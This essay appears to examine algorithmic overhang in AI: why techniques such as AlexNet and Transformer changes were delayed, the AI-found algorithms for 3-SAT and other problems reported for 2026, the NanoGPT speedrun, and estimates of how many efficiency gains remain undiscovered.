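A weakness of gwern's argument is that it also fits bad methods. In 1995, a method that performed poorly but was expected to improve on bigger computers might have been a future winner or a poor method. gwern asks which performance graph should have changed people's minds, and cannot remember seeing one for neural networks. But making such a graph might not have taken much compute. Small experiments can show that one method improves faster with compute than another well before the gain is large, as they did for LSTMs and Transformers. If nobody made that comparison for neural networks and their rivals, part of the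 delay was due to neglect, although the small datasets of the time would have limited how far the curves could extend.

Lack of belief also seems to have delayed large language models. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern's essay on GPT-3, quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas for deep learning "were all there". In Sutskever's view, people lacked labelled data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work. GPT-3 took only about twice as much training compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. At least one company could therefore have trained a language model of nearly that size more than two years before GPT-3.

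gwern goes further and suggests that older recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, would probably have worked too, because the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. That is much less convincing. If the curves fitted to small models hold, an LSTM would have needed thousands of times more compute at GPT-3's scale, which nobody could have paid for.

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes a similar problem that depends on the kind of computer available as well as its power. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that suits them badly can look like a failure. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that current chips favour Transformers and may be holding back alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it.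 An idea that loses the lottery lacks a prerequisite, either a suitable chip or suitable software. If it needs a new chip, it is not part of an algorithmic overhang.

### Image recognition before AlexNet

The long wait for AlexNet's success in 2012 may not be a case of neglect, because AlexNet differed from LeCun's earlier networks mainly in size. Both were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across an image. Karpathy writes in *nature of progress in deep learning* that LeCun would have found AlexNet's design and training method "extremely recognizable" in 1989. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

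LeCun's networks had been a commercial success. At one point they read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But they did badly on larger and more complex images, and by 2008 many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who was then a sceptic, recalls in Communications of the ACM that most of the field did not expect neural networks to compete with hand-designed features. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title made a leading conference less likely to accept it. Malik told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets the field used would convince people.

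That was a reasonable demand, but neural networks could hardly meet it before ImageNet. The datasets that vision researchers took seriously had too few labelled images to train a large network. The researchers dismissed MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which neural networks did well, as a toy.

Fei-Fei Li started building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and the new one would have 14 million in nearly 22,000. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks that was only a couple of years old when they began, cut this to two years. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". When she published the dataset in 2009, the conference accepted it only as a poster.

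Li then turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. In 2012, AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 85% of the images, 10 percentage points more than the previous winner.

The other new development was cheap parallel computing. In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. AlexNet's creators trained it on two gaming cards, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor. If the processor was 200 times slower, a week of training on the cards would have taken almost four years on the processor.

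AlexNet therefore belongs in the last row of the table above, because both compute and a dataset were missing. In 1998, neither a bigger computer nor ImageNet would have been enough alone. The two were available together only from 2009, and no team entered a deep neural network in the first two ImageNet contests. So the field neglected the approach for at most about three years, not the 23 years between LeCun's first digit recognizer and AlexNet. The field also somewhat neglected the dataset, but few people could have afforded to build it without Mechanical Turk or something like it.

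The sceptics changed their minds quickly. They wondered whether the result would extend to other tasks and whether other groups could repeat it, so they tested both in their laboratories. Malik writes that the evidence was clear within a year or two.

### Improvements that vanish under fair tuning

Researchers can also neglect a published technique, often with good reason. Suppose 10 out of 100 new techniques help. If the usual experiments detect 9 of those 10 but also show false gains for 27 of the other 90, the literature will contain 36 reported improvements, of which only a quarter are real. A team that tries eight of them can expect two to work, and may decide to work on something else instead.

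False gains are common because inventors tend to tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) studied metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of a 2006 method. Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning each. On photographs of birds, the 2006 method's closest match was correct 68.1% of the time, more often than any newer method's. On two other image collections, the best newer method beat it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

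The old method's bad reputation apparently came from a 2016 implementation that used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. Most later papers copied its low scores instead of rerunning the method. Many researchers also chose their settings by checking results on the test images, which makes any method look better than it is.

Other parts of AI have had the same problem. Davis Blalock and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 81 ways of pruning a neural network, or removing connections it does not need, and found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. The engineering society SPE reported this along with a 2019 study in which six of seven neural networks for recommending films and other products failed to beat simpler, older methods once those methods were properly tuned.

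The evidence on language models is more relevant to an overhang today. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) implemented many proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase and tested most of them in a model of about 223 million parameters. Of the 51 variants reported, 15 finished with a lower loss than the standard Transformer, only eight of them by more than 0.02. Five of those eight used similar gated functions, such as SwiGLU, in the feed-forward layers. The other three, including two mixture-of-experts designs, added parameters but used only some of them for each token.

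Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check for mistakes, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct. The researchers deliberately kept the training settings fixed, which could have penalized a technique that needed different ones. But when they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, none matched the standard model.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, scored them on 12 benchmarks and used repeated runs to estimate the effect of chance. Six changes seemed to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the gains passed a stricter test that allows for the number of comparisons, and one of those changes made training break down at 3 billion parameters.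 The other, a modified attention formula called Softpick, raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points.

A weak baseline can make a whole series of new optimizers, the methods that turn gradients into steps, look like discoveries. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tuned AdamW and ten rivals, then compared how much text each needed to reach the same loss. The inventors of many of these rivals had claimed they were 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. None was more than 1.4 times faster, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best ones, including Muon, were only about 1.1 times faster. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing just the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a badly chosen baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold speed-up.

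That result removes most of the claimed progress in optimizers, but it also means that several research groups missed a twofold gain in their own baseline, which they could have had by tuning one number.

Strict tests can also reject useful techniques. QK-norm, which stabilizes the training of large models, was one of the six changes that seemed to help in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but it failed the stricter test. Even techniques that do well in a convincing test may not be adopted. Narang and colleagues showed a clear benefit from mixture-of-experts in 2021, yet Meta trained its largest model of 2024 without it.

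False improvements make the number of published ideas a very poor guide to the number of useful ones, and they make it easier for a real gain to go unused after publication. Finding such a gain requires testing old ideas carefully, not inventing new ones. But the two Transformer studies suggest that this search would find little among small changes to the design, at least at the sizes they tested. Developers have already widely adopted the best techniques from the 2021 study, and the 2026 study added one modest gain.

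### The cases sorted by cause

The table gives the most likely main cause of each delay.

| Technique | Main cause of the delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights scaled by fan-in | Neglect of a published rule | High |
| ReLU | Neglect, or possibly compute gating | Low |
| Residual connections | Compute gating | High |
| Batch and layer normalization | Compute gating | Medium |
| Adaptive step sizes for small batches | Missing prerequisite: datasets large enough to need them | Medium |
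| Shifted images and dropout for digit recognition | Neglect | Medium |
| AlexNet | Compute gating and a missing dataset | High |
| Transformer | Missing prerequisites: Adam, residual connections and layer normalization | Medium |
| QK-norm | Compute gating | Medium |
| Balance of model size and training text | Neglect for about two years | High |
| Mixture-of-experts in large language models | Neglect by some leading companies | Medium |
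| Filtering of web text | Neglect | Medium |
| Reasoning training, narrow gains | Neglect from 2022 | Medium |
| Reasoning training, broad gains | Missing prerequisites: better base models and longer contexts | Medium |

Neglect is the main cause of the delay in seven of the 14 cases, so half of them support an overhang, but confidence is high for only two of those seven. The share is probably lower among techniques in general, because people tend to discuss the ones that came surprisingly late.

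Most of the neglected techniques produced smaller gains than the others. The fan-in rule and the right balance of model size and text each improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and better data improved it by a factor of up to 12 in small models, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM may be a factor of thousands. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of its total gain for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer. That total leaves out better data, but even if everything else in it had been neglected, neglect would account for only 28%.

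## Algorithms in computer science that went unfound for decades

A shortage of computing power or data explains at least part of the delay for most of the late techniques in AI. Theoretical computer science offers a cleaner test, because slow hardware doesn't explain why a result there took decades to appear. Such a result consists of an algorithm and a proof that it is correct and fast on every input, and a person can write both with pen and paper.

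In October and November 2026, AI systems found algorithms of this kind for three problems that experts had studied since the last century.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions, called clauses, on n true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three variables or their opposites with "or", as in "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the clauses. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, and the best earlier algorithms took about 1.31^n.

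In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Each extra variable would then multiply this minimum by a fixed factor greater than 1.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm's running time is roughly

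2^(n × log log n/√(log n)),

with a constant multiplying the exponent. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so the factor for each extra variable sinks towards 1. The algorithm can also count the solutions, and it works for clauses of any fixed length. OpenAI published a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens (about as much text as a hundred long books) in the process.

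Simpler proofs soon followed, with Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posting one by October 28. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that, a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof they call "elementary and self-contained". They say the main ideas were theirs, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches.

Vyas notes in *On Super Strong ETH* that three different families of methods for k-SAT, the satisfiability problem with k variables per clause, had all stalled at the same kind of bound. This led some researchers to conjecture that no method could do better, but the limit turned out to come from those three families and not from the problem itself.

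### Whether the tools were already there

Majdoddin (2026) explains the main idea in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm first turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes is joined by an edge. Roughly speaking, each node is a group of clauses with a table of the variable settings that satisfy them, and each edge carries bits on which the two groups it joins must agree. Multiplying the table entries for each possible choice of edge bits and adding up the products gives the number of solutions.

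Calculating that sum directly takes far too long. The algorithm instead rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of terms, some with minus signs, and each term is quick to calculate if the algorithm handles the nodes in the right order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

Suppose a network with S bits on its edges takes 2^(eS) steps. Trying every combination gives e = 1. Each level of the recursion squares K, the number of nodes the method can handle, and multiplies e by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so e falls in proportion to 1/√(log K). The number of clauses limits K, which produces the √(log n) in the running time. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that thins out formulas with too many clauses.

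Some of the ingredients are very old. Majdoddin builds the smallest case with the eight-square identity,

(a₁² + … + a₈²)(b₁² + … + b₈²) = c₁² + … + c₈²,

where each c is a sum of products of an a and a b. Multiplying out the left side gives 64 terms, but the right side has only eight squares. The identity dates from about 1818. The thinning step is from around 2000, by the same researchers who developed the hypothesis. But Anthropic also cites papers from 2019, 2022 and 2026 on the cost of calculating with such networks, so the way of looking at the problem is partly recent.

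So someone could probably have found a proof like this twenty years ago, especially since Mazor and Pass used elementary tools. Nobody can be sure, because they already knew the hypothesis was false when they wrote theirs. The model that discovered the algorithm also needed modern hardware, even though the algorithm itself did not.

### Faster only on impossibly large inputs

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

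Majdoddin estimates that e has to fall to about one ten-thousandth for the algorithm to beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT. Because e shrinks only with the square root of log K, log K must be around 100 million, even before allowing for unfavourable constants. Majdoddin's improved version of Anthropic's algorithm beats the earlier ones at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. No algorithm that uses the same kind of recursion could beat them below about 2^6000 variables.

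Programs that use a method called conflict-driven clause learning have long worked well on most of the SAT formulas people need to solve. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new approach will never beat this method.

The theoretical consequences are also smaller than they first appeared. Hundreds or even thousands of results about how hard other problems are assumed the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict.

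The discovery did lead to others. Within about two weeks, Strassle and Subercaseaux used it to settle a conjecture by Richard Lipton about replacing lucky guesses with systematic search (*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, 2026). The standard translation into 3-SAT made the formula too large for the new algorithm to help, so they used a method from a 1977 paper to cut the computation into short segments and translated each separately.

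### Linear programming and spanning trees

Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost of a diet, under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. It is usually fast but can take exponentially long. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method is always reasonably efficient, but its number of steps depends on how many digits the input numbers have. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

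On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which researchers had sought for more than forty years. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimization. The other was whether a short path of edges always joins two corners of the shape defined by a linear program's constraints. OpenAI's AI showed that it does not, so an algorithm that is efficient in every case can't simply follow the edges, as the simplex method does. Practical solvers already handle problems with millions of variables, and a better worst-case guarantee does not by itself make them faster.

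The third problem is to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Otakar Borůvka published a method in 1926. An algorithm from 1995 runs in expected time proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that achieves proportional time without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers checked, simplified and clarified its ideas.

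The practical gain is again close to nothing. Bernard Chazelle's algorithm from 2000 missed linear time only by a slowly growing factor that stays below five for any network anyone could store. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast, up to a constant factor, as any non-random method that works by comparing costs, but they could not say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also uses the costs only by comparing them, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm runs in linear time too, which went unproven for 24 years.

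| Problem | Earlier milestone | Result in 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | Hypothesis of 1999 that exponential time is necessary | Less than exponential time | None on any input that fits in a computer |
| Linear programming | Efficient algorithm of 1979, with steps that depend on the digits | Strongly polynomial algorithm | Not yet clear |
| Minimum spanning tree | Linear time with random choices, 1995 | Linear time without them | Negligible |

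### How many open problems have fallen

These three are part of a much larger wave. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and checks which have been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four.

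djbinder found no sign that the AI results were mostly counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Ranking by mentions matters because it fixes the list without regard to what AI can do. Announcements of successes leave out how many problems the AI was given. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700.

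Even a fair list of famous problems is a poor guide to how often experts miss things, because problems become famous by going unsolved for a long time. Every solution to a famous problem is therefore late, even if experts find nearly everything else on time. Most of these problems are also not about algorithms, so solving them does not produce faster methods.

### Proofs compared with training experiments

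The three algorithms are the best evidence so far that a capable community can overlook something for decades even when it has enough hardware. The problems were well studied and exactly stated, and solving one would have made anyone's career. These cases count against the view that researchers in a crowded field soon find whatever there is to find.

The argument is less weak when restricted to useful improvements, as in Christiano's claim that leading projects had already made the easy ones. Businesses had little to gain from a better worst-case bound, and where they needed speed, as in practical SAT solving, people had made great progress without the theory. A training method that halves the cost of a large language model is worth far more money than any of the three algorithms.

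The larger difference is in how much computation it takes to test an idea. Anthropic has not published the size of the model that wrote the 14 million tokens. If the model uses between 100 billion and a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, writing them took between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP. This estimate leaves out some of the computation for processing long texts, and perhaps earlier failed searches. Even so, it is comparable to one of Patel and Han's small training runs, which took 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 once took at least 10,000 times as much.

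Some proofs take much more computation. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of work by one agent, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

A proof is also either right or wrong, whereas the result of a training run varies by chance. If chance moves the final loss by 0.02, as Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, and a new technique lowers it by 0.01, it takes 32 runs with the technique and 32 without it before the average difference is twice its standard error. Even then, the result holds only for the model size tested, while a proof covers every size.

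Checking proofs also takes work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove in Lean that a trivial calculation runs in polynomial time, a step people skip on paper. After Fortnow had drafted the post, however, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result about randomized algorithms that the post had listed as having none. People also have to understand a proof before they can build on it, and many complained that OpenAI's October papers were badly written. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) replies that the first versions of proofs people write are often no clearer, and that Fortnow gave up on fully understanding some celebrated proofs.

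Training experiments have the advantage of showing partial progress. A researcher can take a slightly lower loss as a sign that an idea may be worth pursuing, while nine tenths of a proof may be worth nothing. AI systems that work on AI training can use this signal, but getting it requires compute.

The evidence from theory applies best to methods that do the same calculation faster, such as FlashAttention. A researcher can prove that the output is unchanged, or compare it with the old output, and then time the program on one chip. Nine of the 36 pretraining techniques in Barnett's list were of this kind. Researchers have to train models to find out whether the other 27 help.

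## How large the stock of undiscovered techniques might be

Undiscovered techniques can't be counted, so every estimate of the stock is indirect. Researchers can track how much a long search on a single task finds, measure how far current methods are from some limit, or extrapolate from past progress. These approaches measure different things, and their estimates range from a factor of two to a factor of 10^15.

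### A long search on one small task

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and their model must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text, and they must submit enough runs to show that luck is an unlikely explanation for meeting the target.

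The starting time of 45 minutes came from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster.

| Speed-up reached | Time | Date | New records since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 22.3 minutes | October 2024 | 3 |
| 4× | 10.8 minutes | November 2024 | 4 |
| 8× | 5.0 minutes | November 2024 | 4 |
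| 16× | 169 seconds | Second half of 2025 | 16 |
| 32× | 84 seconds | 2026 | 52 |
| 68× | 40 seconds | 2026 | 12 |
| 403× | 6.7 seconds | October 2026 | 1 |

Until training was 32 times as fast, the gains shrank much as one would expect if the stock of undiscovered techniques were running out. On average, each of the first 11 records cut training time by nearly a fifth, and each of the 52 that led from 16× to 32× cut it by 1.3%. The next 13 records together sped up training by another factor of more than 12.

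Until early 2025, nearly all the progress came from learning more per token. Training time fell 15-fold, and the amount of text fell almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Engineering became more important later. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings from 2025, which add up to 19 seconds for machine-learning ideas and 9 seconds for engineering. Three upgrades of PyTorch, the software library the contestants use, together made training 1.13 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 3% of the progress from 45 minutes to 40 seconds.

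Some of the early gains came from published techniques that Karpathy's baseline didn't use, rather than from new discoveries. The second and fifth records together doubled the speed, mostly by adding known techniques, such as rotary encoding and QK-norm, or by using better settings.

### Muon and the transfer to larger models

The contest's best-known product is the optimizer Muon, which arrived with the third record. The gradient for a layer is a matrix, a table of numbers that one can split into independent directions, each with its own strength. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so that training also makes progress along the weak ones. An exact calculation would be too slow. Muon therefore shrinks the matrix and then applies the formula

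s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times to every strength s at once, using only matrix multiplications. Strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 come out as 0.71 and 0.70.

Jordan estimates that Muon needs about two-thirds as much text as Adam and adds less than 2% to the running time. Somebody could probably have found Muon several years earlier. Its formula is a variant of a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933, and a related optimizer, Shampoo, dates from 2018. Jordan's group tuned the details in a similar contest on small images, where a test takes very little compute.

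The contest's gains partly carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled up the version of October 18, 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. This 2.5-fold saving is smaller than the 3.4- to 3.8-fold gain that the contest had reached by then on small models. Wen and Hall compared Muon with a well-tuned AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and found only about a 1.1-fold advantage, although DeepSeek still chose Muon for V4. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says that many of the recent improvements in nanochat also came from the contest.

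Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026 and adds that the list contains only ideas that worked. The list therefore doesn't show how many attempts it takes to find a useful idea.

### What the latest record adds

Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the benefit comes from ordinary phrases, but on a few passages that occur only one to five times in that text, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

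Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest ways to predict text, so a large gain had been available to anyone who combined it with the contest's other techniques. But the table of word counts draws on about 50 times as much text as the early 2025 record used for training. The table can also lower the loss without improving the model's reasoning. A large model would probably gain much less, because it can memorize more of the common phrases itself.

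The sequence of records can be a misleading guide to how many techniques remain undiscovered. In early 2026, the contestants were running short of one kind of idea, but another kind would still work. Extrapolating from the shrinking gains would have missed this and suggested that little was left. The pace also depends on how many people are looking. The record stayed near three minutes from January 2025 until at least mid-July, then fell by a fifth in three months. AI agents now take part in such searches too, although Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that its agents struggled to come up with new ideas.

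### The distance to human learning and beyond

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) approaches the question from the other end. It puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years. It guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, people learn

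10^29 / 10^24 = 10^5

times more efficiently, a gap of five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their time in concentrated study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful. The brain also evolved through blind search and had to fit in a body, and some people learn much better than others with similar brains. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that improvements in these areas could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of 12 is a factor of a trillion. Forethought presents its analysis as a rough research note.

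The first five orders depend heavily on which model one compares with a person.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's 2025 guess for GPT-6 | 10^29 | 100,000 |
| Largest runs, by Mohri and colleagues' figure | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, estimated from its size and training text | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9 |

Each row assumes that the model has learned about as much as a person. All of these models have learned far more facts and languages than any person has, but people learn some things from much less experience. The figure for DeepSeek leaves out reinforcement learning and whatever the model gained from the output of other models. The figure for the brain is uncertain by several orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much of its activity a computer would have to reproduce.

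The gap looks much wider when measured in text. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in 219 million words, or about 285 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 32 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. But the brain does about 10,000 times more computation per token than V4-Pro does in training, so the gap in total compute is far smaller. People also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, which the word count excludes.

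The lifetime figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that produced the newborn's brain. If evolution mainly supplied knowledge, a lifetime of learning resembles the last stage of training, and the true gap is smaller. But the genome can pass on only so much knowledge. Its three billion letters hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, while the brain has roughly 10^14 connections, so genes cannot set each connection separately. They could still supply a good layout, useful instincts and an excellent learning rule.

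People who believe the overhang is large hope to find a better learning rule. The brain is evidence that such a rule may exist, but not that it would run efficiently on today's chips, as the definition of an algorithmic overhang requires. Evolution produced the brain through an enormous search, but we can't infer from this how long people would need to find such a rule.

### Extending past progress

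The third approach assumes that future progress will resemble past progress, but estimates of past progress vary widely. In its 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought compares two figures from Gundlach and colleagues' work. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed budget, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone is worth a factor of about 91, which would leave a factor of only 1.7 for everything else.

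Each figure gives a different forecast when extended at the same yearly rate.

| Past progress over eight years | The same rate for ten years |
|---|---|
| 21,400×, with growing compute | 260,000× |
| 155×, at 10^18 FLOP | 550× |
| 1.7×, at 10^18 FLOP and without the switch to Transformers | 2× |

The smallest figure is hard to reconcile with the speedrun, whose baseline took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND approximation. Contestants cut the text needed almost 14-fold in eight months without replacing the Transformer. A weak baseline explains part of the difference, and many of the tricks suit that one small task. Even so, progress at a fixed small budget had probably been slow partly because few people were trying to improve models of that size.

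Another reason past gains from data are an unreliable guide is that developers can clean the same web archive only once. No comparable curve exists for reasoning training, the largest recent advance. Forethought suspects that the benefit grows with scale, because small models rarely succeed and stop improving sooner, but it knows of no clean measurement. Reasoning training may matter most on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, for which researchers have no agreed test.

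### A fixed pool or pools that open with compute

Behind any such extrapolation is an assumption about the stock itself. Forethought describes two possibilities.

If the pool of techniques is fixed, all the improvements are available from the start and researchers gradually find them. A technique that cuts the compute needed for training to a third today would do the same in two years. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, but larger experiments don't make a good technique easier to recognize. The past rate of discovery then has little to do with growth in compute.

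Alternatively, undiscovered techniques may form a series of pools that open as training runs grow. A technique that gives a 3× gain now might give 100× later, and researchers explore each pool as more of them get access to enough compute. Suppose an unknown technique gives a 1.1× gain at 10^24 FLOP, which is easy to miss, and the gain grows as fast as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. At 10^26 FLOP, the gain would be at least 5× and hard to overlook.

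Under the second model, if compute stops growing, the only techniques left to find are those in pools already open. Automated researchers could empty those pools and then have to wait for more hardware. But a later increase in compute might open a larger pool than any before. Forethought gives the example of an intelligence explosion that begins when training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP, which might draw on many algorithms that were unavailable at 10^27. The second model can therefore support either a low or a high estimate of future progress. It lowers the estimate of what researchers achieved without growing compute, but it also makes past progress a weaker guide to pools nobody has explored.

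Forethought offers two analogies for why larger pools might hold more undiscovered techniques. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. Similarly, organizing 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organizing ten well. Forethought calls the matter uncertain.

Which model is right affects policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If most techniques depend on scale, the cap would slow that fall, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. In that case, a plan to let training runs grow while holding algorithms back would be hard to carry out, because the best techniques would become more obvious every year.

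The evidence from pretraining suggests that larger budgets open new pools of techniques, since the Transformer, the rebalancing of model size and training text, and probably mixture-of-experts all gain more at larger budgets. The speedrun suggests that an open pool can still contain many undiscovered techniques after years of research. A better test would put equal effort into contests at several model sizes and compare how many useful ideas turn up at each. The speedrun already has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, but that model is less than three times the size of the one in the first track.

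### Byrnes's low estimate

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a much lower figure than most. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings for it, core learning methods have become less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% better each year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined, and another 2 to techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not cover. Multiplied together, the high-end figures give 9.

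Byrnes puts other improvements in separate categories. Methods that make it practical to process long texts seem very important to him, but he doesn't know how to quantify their effect. Engineering might speed up a careless first implementation 20-fold and a tidier one 3-fold, but these gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. He also counts better data separately, and he doesn't regard reasoning training as an efficiency gain.

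Byrnes estimates how much researchers have already found. To infer how much remains, he relies on the view that people quickly approach the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. The speedrun is some evidence against that view, at least for small models. Byrnes also excludes paradigm changes, from which he expects the largest gain.

### The ranges compared

| Method | Range | What the range covers |
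|---|---|---|
| Sustained search | 68 to 400 times | Gains found on one small task in about two and a half years |
| Distance to human learning | 10 to 100,000 times | The gap for different choices of model, without the uncertainty about the brain |
| Distance to the limits of software | 10^5 to 10^15 times | The same gap plus 4 to 10 orders of magnitude |
| Past progress extended for ten years | 2 to 260,000 times | Different treatments of compute and of the Transformer |
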